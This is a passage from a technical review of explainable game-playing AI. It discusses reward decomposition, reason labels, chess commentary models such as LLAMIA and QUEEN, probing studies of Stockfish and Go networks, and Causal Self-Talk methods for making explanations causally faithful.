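None of the explanations consistently helped people predict the next attack, and no group improved over the session. At one decision point, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, apparently because they overlooked how much the player's own health mattered. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. The group with both also hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. More information gave people a better general understanding of the player but sometimes kept them from making a simple, correct guess.

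### Choosing moves from readable forecasts

Reward decomposition is of little use in chess or Go, where the only reward is usually the result of the game. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, replace the kinds of reward with forecasts of quantities that people choose. For each move, one network forecasts these quantities, and a second network computes the Q-value from the forecasts alone:

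Q(s,a) = C(F₁(s,a), …, Fₙ(s,a))

KataGo outputs its ownership forecast alongside the move. Here the forecasts are made from the position first, and the player has to use them to choose its move.

The researchers also stop a gradient here, this time from the move loss. That loss trains only the second network, C, and the forecasts learn only from what later happens in the game. Otherwise, training might make the number labelled "damage to the top base" represent whatever helps to choose moves instead of the damage.

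Because C need not be a simple sum, each forecast's contribution is not obvious. Lin and colleagues measure the contributions with integrated gradients, along a path from the forecasts for the rejected move to those for the chosen move. The contributions add up to the difference between the two moves' Q-values, apart from small numerical errors.

They tested the method on Tug of War, a game they built in StarCraft II. Each side buys buildings that send units along two lanes towards the enemy's bases. A player with 17 forecasts won nearly 100% of its games against the opponent it had trained with. A network of the same shape that did not learn the forecasts failed to learn the game, probably because all its information had to pass through 17 numbers with no guidance on how to use them. In two simpler games, the method played as well as standard networks.

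The explanations also exposed mistakes. In one Tug of War game against an unfamiliar opponent, a large force attacked in the bottom lane. The player had enough money to defend but bought only one building and lost. Its forecasts showed a stronger defence from buying more buildings, but it gave more weight to the damage it predicted it would do later in the top lane. It had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

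In another game, the player balances a pole on a moving cart. With the cart near the right end of the track, the player pushed it left, and the explanation correctly gave the edge as the reason. In the mirrored position, the player again pushed left, towards the nearer edge. This time the explanation gave the angle of the pole as the reason, which suggests that the player had not learned to avoid the left edge.

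This design requires people to supply a good list of quantities, because the second network cannot use anything the forecasts leave out. Seventeen quantities were enough for Tug of War, but a short list for chess that did not weaken the player would be much harder to write.

### Labels for reasons

A chess coach would often explain a move by naming a reason instead of giving numbers. In the *TED* framework, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) train a network on examples labelled with both a decision and the reason for it. The simplest version needs no separate output for reasons, because it merges the decision and the reason into one label. For example, a game-playing network that would otherwise choose between "corner" and "centre" would choose between "corner, to block" and "centre, to make a threat".

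They tried this on tic-tac-toe. For each of the 4,520 positions in which the game is not over, they chose a move and a reason by applying four rules in order: complete a row (*Win*), stop the opponent from completing one (*Block*), put two in a row with the third square free (*Threat*), or take the best empty square (*Empty*). Combining the nine squares with the four reasons gives 36 labels. The network had one hidden layer of 200 units and trained on 90% of the positions.

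On the remaining positions, a network trained only on moves chose the right one 96.5% of the time, and a network trained on the merged labels did so 97.4% of the time. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (2018), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the second network gave both the right move and the right reason 96.3% of the time. The improvement in moves is about four positions out of some 450, so it could be chance. There is firmer evidence that adding reasons did not visibly reduce move accuracy.

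The test was also easy, because four fixed rules produced all the reasons, and anyone who knows the board and the move can work out which rule applied. Hind and colleagues point out that when people supply the reasons, they may word the same reason differently, which would split one label into several. They also state that the method aims to reproduce a human expert's reasoning and does not examine how the model reached its decision.

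Merging the labels does solve one problem with separate heads. Suppose a network is unsure about a tic-tac-toe position and the possible pairs have these probabilities.

| Move | Block | Threat | Total for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Centre | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Total for the reason | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

A move head that has learned each move's total probability picks the centre, at 0.55. A separate explanation head picks *Block*, at 0.60. Together they output "centre, to block", a pair with a probability of only 0.15. Each head chose its own most likely answer, but most of the probability of *Block* comes from the corner move, so the network has attached one move's reason to another. With merged labels, the network picks "corner, to block", the most likely pair at 0.45.

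But the merged label has also changed the move. The centre is the more likely move overall, and it loses only because its probability is split between two reasons. To avoid this, a program can choose the move first and then find the most likely reason for it. Given the centre, the probability of *Threat* is 0.40/0.55 = 0.73, so the output is "centre, to make a threat". A network with two heads can do the same if its explanation head also takes the chosen move as input.

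Two heads are also more practical for larger games. Merging the 4,672 outputs of AlphaZero's policy head with 50 reasons would require 233,600 outputs, most of which would rarely occur in training, while a separate explanation head would add only 50 outputs. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), a follow-up to TED, lists such a multitask version as an alternative and raises the question of what to do when some examples have no explanation. With two heads, training can omit the explanation loss for those examples. The network could then learn moves from millions of games and reasons from the few thousand labelled positions.

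## Networks that play and explain in words

A fixed list of labels such as *Block* and *Threat* covers only the reasons someone thought of in advance. Text can name particular pieces, compare moves and describe a line of play. But a network that outputs text needs many written examples to learn from, and researchers first took these from human players.

### Comments learned from players

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people to think aloud as they played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to get past cars and across floating logs. They collected 225 remarks, each attached to one action. They turned the remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that produces a suitable sentence for any situation in the game, and trained a translation network on those sentences. The network's input was the game before the action, the action and the game afterwards.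 In situations kept out of training, its sentence fitted the right rule 69 to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have been right 17 to 20% of the time.

The translator receives no information about the player's internal workings, so two players that made the same jump for different reasons would get the same sentence. Ehsan and colleagues want the explanation a person would give for the same behaviour, and they write that it need not represent the player's real decision process. People still found these sentences more satisfying than a plain announcement of the action or a display of numbers. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) describes a later Frogger translator that produced different styles of rationale when its designers varied its input.

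Chess players write down far more of their reasons. *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues, 2018) uses about 298,000 moves with comments that the researchers collected from a forum whose members annotate their own games. The network receives facts about a move, such as which pieces attack the moved piece and how Stockfish's evaluation changed, and writes a comment.

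About 31% of the forum's comments describe the move, and another 31% give its purpose or the plan behind it. Nearly 30% are general remarks, some about the players or the tournament. Jhamtani and colleagues trained their network only on descriptions, judgements of quality and comparisons with other moves, because they expected the rest to vary too much for a model to learn. This excluded the comments about a move's purpose, which come closest to explaining why someone played it. Human judges rated the network's descriptions about as correct and fluent as those written by forum members.

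In *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, Zang, Yu and Wan (2019) built a chess engine into the commentator so that its comments could include the purpose of moves. The engine has a policy head and a value head, and the text generators share its trunk. The researchers first trained the engine on 36 million moves by players rated at least 2,000 and on games against itself. They then trained the engine and the text generators together, so the text loss also updated the trunk. For a comment about plans, the engine continues the game against itself, and the text generator receives the resulting moves. For a comparison, the generator receives the move played and the move the engine selects.

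One experiment compared two chess engines to find out whether better play leads to better comments. The stronger engine had won 44 of 100 games against the weaker one and lost only one. Chess players rated the comments from 1 to 5.

| Source of the comments | Accuracy | Insight | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.84 |
| Fixed templates | 4.03 | 3.02 | 3.56 |
| Weaker engine | 3.62 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
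| Stronger engine | 3.74 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Stronger engine, all comment types trained together | 3.91 | 3.51 | 3.61 |

The stronger engine led to slightly better ratings. The templates were the most accurate but gave little insight, as expected of sentences that mostly restate the move.

This multitask network both plays and explains, but its comments are about moves that forum members had played. The engine's own choice appears only as a comparison. Zang and colleagues do not report how well the engine played after joint training, so their experiment does not show whether learning to comment helped or harmed its play.

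### Passing engine knowledge as text

Later researchers combined a strong existing engine with a language model that already wrote well. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each new token based on those before it.

In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022), Lee, Wu and colleagues passed the engine's judgement to the language model as short tags. For training, they extracted tags from human comments, such as whether a comment called the move a blunder or suggested a different one, and the language model learned to write comments that agree with the tags. In use, the tags come from the engine Leela, which estimates the chance of winning after the move played and after the best move. The move is tagged "good", "mistake" or "blunder" depending on the difference. The language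 model can therefore learn its wording from weak players' comments without relying on their judgement of the moves, since a strong engine provides that.

Crowdworkers preferred these comments to those of Jhamtani and colleagues' network in 72 to 75% of cases. But they preferred the engine-based comments in only 55 to 67% of cases when the alternative came from a language model given no information about the position. People evidently choose comments vague enough to suit many positions fairly often, so their preferences are weak evidence that a comment fits the position.

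Tags convey only a few facts. A 2025 method for concept-guided commentary, by Kim, Goh and colleagues, uses more information from the engine. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, it combines chess concepts extracted from an engine with a language model, which then comments on a given move. But a list of concepts still omits anything in the engine's activity that isn't on the list.

### LLAMIA and the cost of using text

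In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this loses. Their system, LLAMIA, combines a frozen Leela network, whose weights never change, with a language model of up to 14 billion parameters. When the language model queries the engine, it receives about 150 tokens of text listing Leela's top moves with their probabilities and values. It also receives 32 state tokens, which are lists of numbers that a small network called the bridge computes from the activity of Leela's second-to-last layer. The language model can try a move on the board and query the engine again about the new position.

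The researchers first trained only the bridge, on about 5 million positions, so that the language model could name Leela's preferred move from the state tokens. Then they trained the bridge and the language model together, using rewards for six chess tasks. They also trained a text-only version with the same language model, engine and rewards but no state tokens. They call the difference between the two versions "verbalization debt".

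The table compares the 14-billion-parameter versions. A rank correlation of 1 means the system put the puzzles in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one. Where S I and colleagues' own tables disagree, both numbers appear.

| Task | LLAMIA | Text-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human moves in ordinary games | 53% | 45% |
| Predicting human moves in unusual games, such as those under time pressure | 49% or 57% | 39% |
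| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (rank correlation) | 0.67 or 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Ranking puzzles by how interesting users found them (rank correlation) | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Giving reasons for moves (overlap with human wording, out of 100) | 45.8 or 50.3 | 33.2 |
| Commentary on whole games (rating by GPT-4o, from 0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.40 |

LLAMIA is ahead on every task, whichever numbers are right. Its advantage depends on what the state tokens contain, not just on having 32 extra inputs. Replacing eight of the tokens with tokens from other positions during training lowered the score for interest from 0.52 to 0.38 and for commentary from 0.75 to 0.63. A version that received the state tokens but no text from the engine did almost as well as the full system.

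The state tokens also changed how the language model used the engine. In 40% of commentary episodes, LLAMIA tried a hypothetical move, queried the engine again and compared the results. The text-only version mostly adopted the engine's top recommendation, whatever the task.

The commentary scores are less reliable because GPT-4o's ratings also served as the reward in training. Both versions may have learned to write what GPT-4o rates highly, and one may just have learned it better. As a separate check, 12 chess players rated at least 1700 compared comments on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgements. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its accuracy 4.3, compared with 3.2 for the text-only version, and its insight 4.2, compared with 2.5.

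The players also read comments and estimated which side was ahead. In complicated positions, their estimates correlated with Stockfish's at 0.69 when they read LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 when they read the text-only version's, and 0.15 when they read no comment. In simple positions, the two versions were about equal, at 0.82 and 0.79. Unlike a preference, this tests whether a comment conveys something true about the position. But there were only five complicated positions, so a different selection could easily change the exact numbers.

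S I and colleagues conclude that describing an engine's state in words is a structural bottleneck. Their experiment tested only one kind of summary, so it supports a narrower claim. A longer text that listed every legal move and evaluated more continuations might close part of the gap. Some of the missing information may also be hard to extract in any form. When the researchers trained a small network to predict puzzle interest directly from the same layer of Leela, it scored −0.07, so the language model must contribute much of the interpretation.

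They also built a Go version that uses KataGo. It predicted 48 to 50% of human moves, compared with 36 to 39% for its text-only counterpart, but they did not test it on commentary.

### How QUEEN works

LLAMIA comments mainly on moves people have played. QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues presented in October 2026, chooses a move itself and explains it in writing.

QUEEN consists of a frozen Leela network with 15 layers, a language model with about 3 billion parameters and a set of connecting layers. Leela processes the position once and produces a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares at every layer. The connecting layers sit between the layers of the language model and use cross-attention, which lets one network draw on the activity of another. The language model's activity at the current token provides a query q. Leela's activity for each square j provides a key kⱼ, which the program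 compares with the query, and a content vector vⱼ. Leaving out a scaling factor, each connecting layer adds

tanh(α) · Σ wⱼvⱼ, where w = softmax(q·k₁, …, q·k₆₄)

to the language model's activity. If the query matches the key for e1 best, the result comes mostly from Leela's activity for e1. The number α starts at 0, so at first the connection has no effect, and training opens it gradually. Early layers of Leela feed into early layers of the language model and later ones into later layers, so the text can draw on intermediate steps of Leela's computation as well as its last layer.

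Training begins with questions about chess positions, in four stages:

1. Where the pieces are now, for example which pieces stand on the g-file.
2. What they can do now, for example which pieces can give check.
3. Where the pieces will be after a given sequence of one to eight moves.
4. What they will be able to do then.

A program generates and checks all the answers. At this point, Leela and the language model are frozen, and training updates only the connecting layers and a few new tokens for the squares and pieces. These have their own tokens partly because a word like "bishop" has other meanings in ordinary text. After the four stages, the network answered 96% of the hardest questions correctly and about 99% or more of the others.

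It still had no examples of explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose language model, to write explanations for 15,000 positions. They kept about 8,600 in which the recommended move was legal and not a serious mistake. Training on these produced a player rated 1782.

The next seven rounds adapt an old idea from game programs. The value of a position is the best value that the player can reach with one move:

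V(s) = max −V(s after a), taken over all legal moves a

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. QUEEN's training applies the same step to text. The current model names three promising moves in a position and writes an explanation of each resulting position. Suppose it evaluates these positions at −0.4, +0.3 and +1.1 pawns for the opponent. The first move is then best, worth +0.4 to the player. A second language model merges the three texts into one explanation of the original position, explaining why the first move is best and what is wrong with the others. It is instructed not to add chess ideas of its own. Training on the merged texts teaches QUEEN to write such an explanation directly, without looking a move ahead.

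If one of the three explanations recommends a mistake, the program plays that move and starts again from the resulting position. It does this to find positions that the model gets wrong even though it can handle the positions one move later. Each round yields 150,000 to 285,000 examples. These rounds train the language model as well as the connecting layers, but leave Leela unchanged.

Stockfish checks QUEEN's moves throughout, so QUEEN does not improve entirely by itself. Stockfish supplies a good move if all three candidates are poor, determines whether the merged explanation has a better line of play than the old one, and provides the final numerical evaluation.

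### How well QUEEN plays and explains

QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast online games. Each rating comes from 32 games against engines of known strength, so it could be off by 100 points or more. The dip from 2539 to 2434 after the fifth round may therefore be chance, but the overall rise of 915 points is too large to be.

The next table compares QUEEN with three general-purpose language models and with C1-4B, a chess model of similar size. Tang and colleagues (2026) trained C1-4B with master distillation, which trains a small model on chess reasoning from larger language models. Two columns show how often the first move and the whole line were free of serious mistakes in 1,000 puzzles. In the last three columns, GPT-5.6-Sol scored each model's text from 1 to 5 on the moves it discusses, its use of chess concepts and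 its fluency.

| Model | Rating | First move | Whole line | Moves discussed | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 514 (lost every game) | 43.2% | not measured | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

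QUEEN is clearly the strongest player of the five, but its lead over Gemini for whole lines is only two percentage points, which could be chance. In a quarter of the puzzles where QUEEN's first move was sound, the line it gave to support that move contained a serious mistake. Some of these mistakes may come late enough not to matter. Still, QUEEN often seems to find a good move without having worked out a correct line, much as Leela's policy can rank a move highly without search.

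QUEEN's main weakness is concepts, for which it scored 2.76. In the scoring instructions, a 3 means the text is generally right but contains serious errors about patterns or themes, and a 2 means such errors make up most of it. A typical error would be to call a move a fork when it attacks only one piece. In one explanation from Bhaskar and colleagues, QUEEN's text places a black knight on f8 and describes it as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

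Errors like this can survive all seven rounds because Stockfish checks only moves and evaluations, and nothing else in the process checks whether a "fork" is a fork. If the explanation of a later position contains a false term, the merging model can copy it into QUEEN's training data. The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, may also have favoured its own style, since it rated its own texts alongside the others. But it also gave Gemini a clearly higher score for concepts than it gave QUEEN.

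Fluency is a poor guide to quality here. C1-4B lost all its games and still scored 4.94 for fluency, well above QUEEN.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested what makes the design work by removing parts of it and measuring the result before the seven rounds. With both Leela and the four stages of questions, the language model found a sound first move in 73.9% of the puzzles. This fell to 9.7% when the model received a written list of pieces instead of Leela's activity, and to 1.3% when it kept Leela but skipped the questions. Both reduced versions lost every game. At this stage, then, the language model needed both Leela's knowledge of chess and the questions to learn how to use it.

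Bhaskar and colleagues found that the explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol could be replaced. They trained another version on texts that a program assembled from templates, based on Stockfish's older hand-written formulas. This version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for QUEEN at the same point. In the position with the misplaced knight, the two versions recommend the same queen move for partly different reasons. QUEEN's text mentions support for the centre and a later connection of the rooks, while the other text mentions preparing a pawn advance and keeping a bishop flexible. These reasons are compatible. The two versions may differ internally, or their explanations may differ because of the texts they first learned to imitate.

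### Whose move the text explains

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN's language model merely reads Leela's preferred move from Leela's activity and then adds a justification. They selected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost as good as the best one. QUEEN chose the same move as Leela in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1% and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. Because QUEEN differed from Leela in more than half of the positions, they conclude that it does not simply reproduce Leela's policy.

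This is only weak evidence against the shortcut. When five moves are nearly equal, a slightly inaccurate copy of Leela's policy would also often pick a different move from Leela's. QUEEN could also select its own move first and then generate a justification for it, and a comparison with Leela would not reveal this.

QUEEN's text explains QUEEN's move, not Leela's. When the two moves differ, the text gives reasons for a move that Leela did not rank first. Even when they match, Leela's policy head chose its move without the language model. Leela is also the stronger player, so QUEEN's play lacks some of what makes Leela strong, and QUEEN's text cannot fully explain Leela's play even in principle.

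QUEEN's own move is more closely connected to the text, because QUEEN writes the prose first and then fills in a field with its best move. Each token depends on those before it, so the prose can influence the final move, which is impossible when a policy head and an explanation head run side by side. But the prose usually names the move. In the printed example, the second paragraph begins by recommending the queen move, so QUEEN only has to repeat it in the final field.

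The training texts were written in the opposite order. A program picked the best of the three candidates by its number, and the merging model then had to justify this choice, even if the three explanations seemed to favour another move. QUEEN thus learned from reasons written after the move was chosen, and its activity may likewise determine the move before the first word of the explanation appears.

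## Whether the explaining output reports what caused the move

When a move head and an explanation head run in parallel, the trunk processes the position and feeds both heads. The explanation head's output does not affect the move, so if someone overwrites the reason "back-rank mate" with "fork", the network still plays the same move.

The main objection to explanation heads is that their output may not report what caused the move. A correct reason shows that the trunk contains the information needed to produce it, but not that the move head uses that information.

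Suppose the trunk passes two numbers to both heads in the mating example. The first is 1 when Black's pawns trap the king, and the second is 1 when White's rook has an open path to the last rank. The explanation head outputs "back-rank mate" when the first number is 1. The move head uses only the second number and plays the rook to e8 whenever it is 1. The network then outputs the right move and the right reason, but the trapped king did not affect the choice of move. Setting the first number to 0 inside the network changes the reason but not the move. If Black's h-pawn were on h6, the network would still play the rook to e8, although the move would no longer be mate.

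Reward decomposition and QUEEN at least partly avoid this objection. In reward decomposition, the values given as reasons add up to the total used to choose the move. QUEEN writes its prose before its move.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a clear case of unused information in small language models they had trained to play tic-tac-toe. Probes perfectly distinguished boards that cannot arise in a legal game from legal ones, but the models still played ordinary moves on the illegal boards. Training had never rewarded them for doing anything else there. An explanation head on such a network could correctly output "this position is impossible" even though that information played no part in choosing the move.

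To find out what the moves did depend on, Nagar and Tan used activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. When they copied the activity from layer 25 of 28, at the point where the model was about to answer, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs. It chose that move in 10 pairs without patching and in 12 with activity from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Since the patch covered only one point in the text, the middle layers may still have influenced the move through their activity at other points.

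Other networks do use what a probe finds. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes experiments on Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict the next move in Othello. A probe could read the board from the network's activity with an error of about 2% per square. When researchers edited the activity so that the probe read a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on that board. Probes were highly accurate for both Othello-GPT and the tic-tac-toe models, so accuracy alone could not show which network used the information.

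*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might cause its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that a powerful enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even if the network does not represent the concept being probed for.

### Probe accuracy and importance in Stockfish

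Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network to rate positions during its search. Pálsson and Björnsson used this network to test whether a probe's accuracy indicates how much a concept matters. They trained a regular version on a large collection of positions, and six restricted versions that were each trained without the positions that contained a particular concept. Each restricted version played 9,000 games against the regular one.

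| Positions left out of training | Loss of strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. Pálsson and Björnsson made up the last concept because they expected it to be irrelevant, and its loss is too small to distinguish from zero.

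They then trained three kinds of probe (a linear model, a set of decision trees and a small neural network) on the activity of the network's second layer. Across the six concepts, the probes' accuracy on the regular version correlated with the loss of strength at 0.68 to 0.73. The probes detected a pair of bishops and a pair of knights almost equally well, although leaving out the bishop positions reduced strength about twice as much as leaving out the knight positions.

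The fall in accuracy from the regular version to the version trained without the concept was a better guide. It correlated with the loss of strength at 0.83 for the linear probe, 0.87 for the decision trees and 0.92 for the neural network. A likely reason is that a probe can detect some concepts from the pieces on the board, whether or not the game-playing network needs them, so these concepts stay easy to detect in the version trained without them. If the game-playing network had developed a representation of the concept because it helped, the probe's accuracy should fall.

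With only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the figures of 0.68 to 0.73 could be chance. Pálsson and Björnsson also acknowledge that the network may have learned other useful things from the positions they left out. As a check, they estimated how the restricted versions valued each piece. The version trained without positions where only one side had the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, as expected.

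Even a perfect measure of this kind would describe a concept's importance over thousands of games. Knowing the value of a queen can be worth 32 Elo points overall yet play no part in choosing a particular move. The method also requires training a new network for every concept.

A probe can also have low accuracy when the information it looks for is present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must have encoded whether White had a queen. But as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting the queen, while a neural network probe followed the true trend more closely. An explanation head that is too simple could likewise fail to output a reason that the trunk contains.

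### Probing Go networks with human comments

Pálsson and Björnsson chose concepts that a program can check on the board. Many Go ideas, such as *sente* (roughly, having the initiative), are too vague for that. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used written comments instead. They collected 458,182 comments on 9,524 games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players. They then trained linear probes to predict from a network's activity whether the comment on a position contained a certain word.

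They probed two networks, ELF OpenGo and a much weaker one that had learned to imitate human moves. The table gives the AUC for several words. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari (a threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
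| Cut (separating two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| "Opponents" (an ordinary word, for comparison) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. They were usually easiest to predict from the later layers, while patterns a program had identified on the board, such as walls and ladders, were easiest to detect in the early layers. The patterns' average AUC was 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the words. Tomlin and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the comments, which often leave out obvious features and mention things that never happened in the game.

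The result for "opponents" shows why a high AUC is not enough to establish that a network uses a concept to choose its moves. A Go network has no use for this word, so the probe must have relied on something else that tends to occur in the same positions. The same could be true of some Go terms. The two networks' scores for individual words also had a correlation of 0.97, despite the large difference in playing strength. The probes may therefore have detected mostly what was happening on the board, which both networks have to represent, and little about how each chooses a move. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that the networks use these concepts when they play.

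### Making the behaviour depend on the explanation

Instead of looking for evidence that a network uses the information behind its explanation, researchers can train it to use the explanation itself. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, did this with an agent, a program that acts in a simulated environment. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness:

- *Correlational faithfulness* is the degree to which the agent's behaviour is consistent with the explanation it outputs.
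- *Causal faithfulness* is the degree to which the behaviour follows a different explanation when someone replaces the original one.

A parallel explanation head can have correlational faithfulness, but it cannot have causal faithfulness, because nothing it outputs reaches the move.

Roy and colleagues tested this in DaxDucks, a task set in a 3D space with five rooms. Four identical ducks stand in the outer rooms, each with one of four invented tags, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent starts each trial in the central room with an instruction like "Collect a gavagai." It can read a duck's tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck. Touching any duck ends the trial, and touching the right one earns a reward. Between trials, there is a 10% chance that the tags are shuffled; otherwise they stay the same. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, so an agent that remembers the tags can collect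 far more rewards than one that searches every time.

The explanation is a message about where the tags are. One version gives a room for each of the four tags, and the other is a sentence that gives the room of the duck the agent has to find. The researchers trained the message on the true locations, which the simulator provides.

They measured correlational faithfulness by comparing the message with the next room the agent visited. For causal faithfulness, they started a trial by inserting a message that placed the right duck in a random room, then counted how often the agent went there. The agent would go to that room about a quarter of the time by chance, since there were four outer rooms.

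They began with an ordinary decoder, which is an explanation head that reads the agent's memory. Its messages were fairly consistent with the agent's behaviour but had no influence on it. Next they fed each message back into the agent at the following step:

m(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(t))

Here m is the memory, x is what the agent observes, z is the message and f is the network that updates the memory. This created a path from the explanation to the behaviour, but causal faithfulness rose only slightly above chance. The message repeats what the memory already contains, so the agent can do just as well by ignoring it.

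Causal Self-Talk (CST) removes this duplication. During training, it replaces the agent's memory with an earlier one but keeps the current message:

m′(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(t′)), where t′ is earlier than t

Suppose the agent has found the gavagai in one of the rooms and its message gives that location. If the program resets the memory to the start of the episode, the agent loses the location and can go straight to the duck only if it uses the message. Roy and colleagues always reset the memory to that point, and they tried three ways of training the agent after a reset.

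*CST-RL* resets the memory with a probability of 3% at each step while the agent is acting. The agent then has to keep collecting rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever use of the message leads to more rewards.

*CST-MR*, short for memory reconstruction, works on recordings of earlier behaviour. It penalises the squared distance between the memory after the reset and the memory the agent would have had without it:

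L = ‖m′(t+1) − m(t+1)‖²

*CST-PD*, short for policy distillation, also uses recordings, but compares policies instead of memories. It adds up the KL divergence between the original policy π and the policy π′ after the reset, over the steps that follow:

L = Σ γ(k) · KL( π(t+k) ‖ π′(t+k) ), with the sum running over k = 1, 2, …

The weight γ(k) can reduce the influence of later steps, but in the experiments it was 1 throughout each stretch of recording.

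Roy and colleagues trained up to ten agents per method. All of them collected similarly high rewards, and CST's messages were about as consistent with the agents' behaviour as the decoders' messages were. The methods differed when the researchers replaced the messages.

| Method | Causal faithfulness, locations of all four tags | Causal faithfulness, one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| CST-RL | Far above the decoders | Largest gain |
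| CST-PD | Far above the decoders | Moderate gain |
| CST-MR | Far above the decoders | Little gain, or it disrupted learning |

In a further test, the researchers shuffled the tags before every trial and inserted messages with the true locations. Agents trained with CST could use this information to collect more rewards, so the messages also gave the researchers a way to control them.

### What Causal Self-Talk costs and leaves open

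CST-RL needs more experience because the agent has to act after each reset. CST-PD and CST-MR avoid this by using recordings, but in all three variants the agent comes to depend on the message as an input. Someone also has to supply correct messages for training.

The message has to contain everything the agent needs after a reset. Four locations are enough in DaxDucks, but Roy and colleagues say that this requirement is unrealistic in more complex environments. They suggest, but did not test, resetting the memory to a more recent point, so that the message would only need to contain what has changed since then.

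The experiment is also limited because the researchers had to reset the agent's memory for an inserted message to take effect. The agent follows the message when it has no other source of information, but in normal operation its memory still contains the locations, and it might act on those and ignore the message. The experiment therefore shows that the message can control the agent, but not that it caused the original behaviour.

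CST-RL may have done well partly because, in this task, a truthful message about the ducks is also the most useful one for collecting rewards. Roy and colleagues point out that this will not always be the case.

DaxDucks is a small simulated world, and the method would be hard to apply to chess. The DaxDucks agent needs a memory because it sees only one room at a time. A chess network receives the whole board at every move, so erasing its memory would hide nothing from it. Researchers would instead have to hide part of the position or of the trunk's activity, and a short reason such as "back-rank mate" could not replace all the lost information. The messages in DaxDucks state facts about the environment, but Roy and colleagues note that a complete answer to "Why did you do that?" might also have to include the agent's goals and plans.

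### Networks trained to describe their own computation

Recent work instead gets the training data for explanations from interventions on the network itself. The experiments below use language models, not game-playing networks.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the results of two kinds of intervention. In the first, activation patching, a model might receive "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced part of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explanation had to state whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In the second, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explanation had to state how the answer would change without the hint.

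After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the results of patching exactly in 64.0% of cases and the effect of the hint in 83.4%, compared with 5.0% and 8.9% without this training. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate when trained to predict Qwen's results, at 54.1% and 58.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computation.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such an advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own internal format, while another model first has to learn to translate it. One of Li and colleagues' results fits this view. When they trained models to describe what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself.

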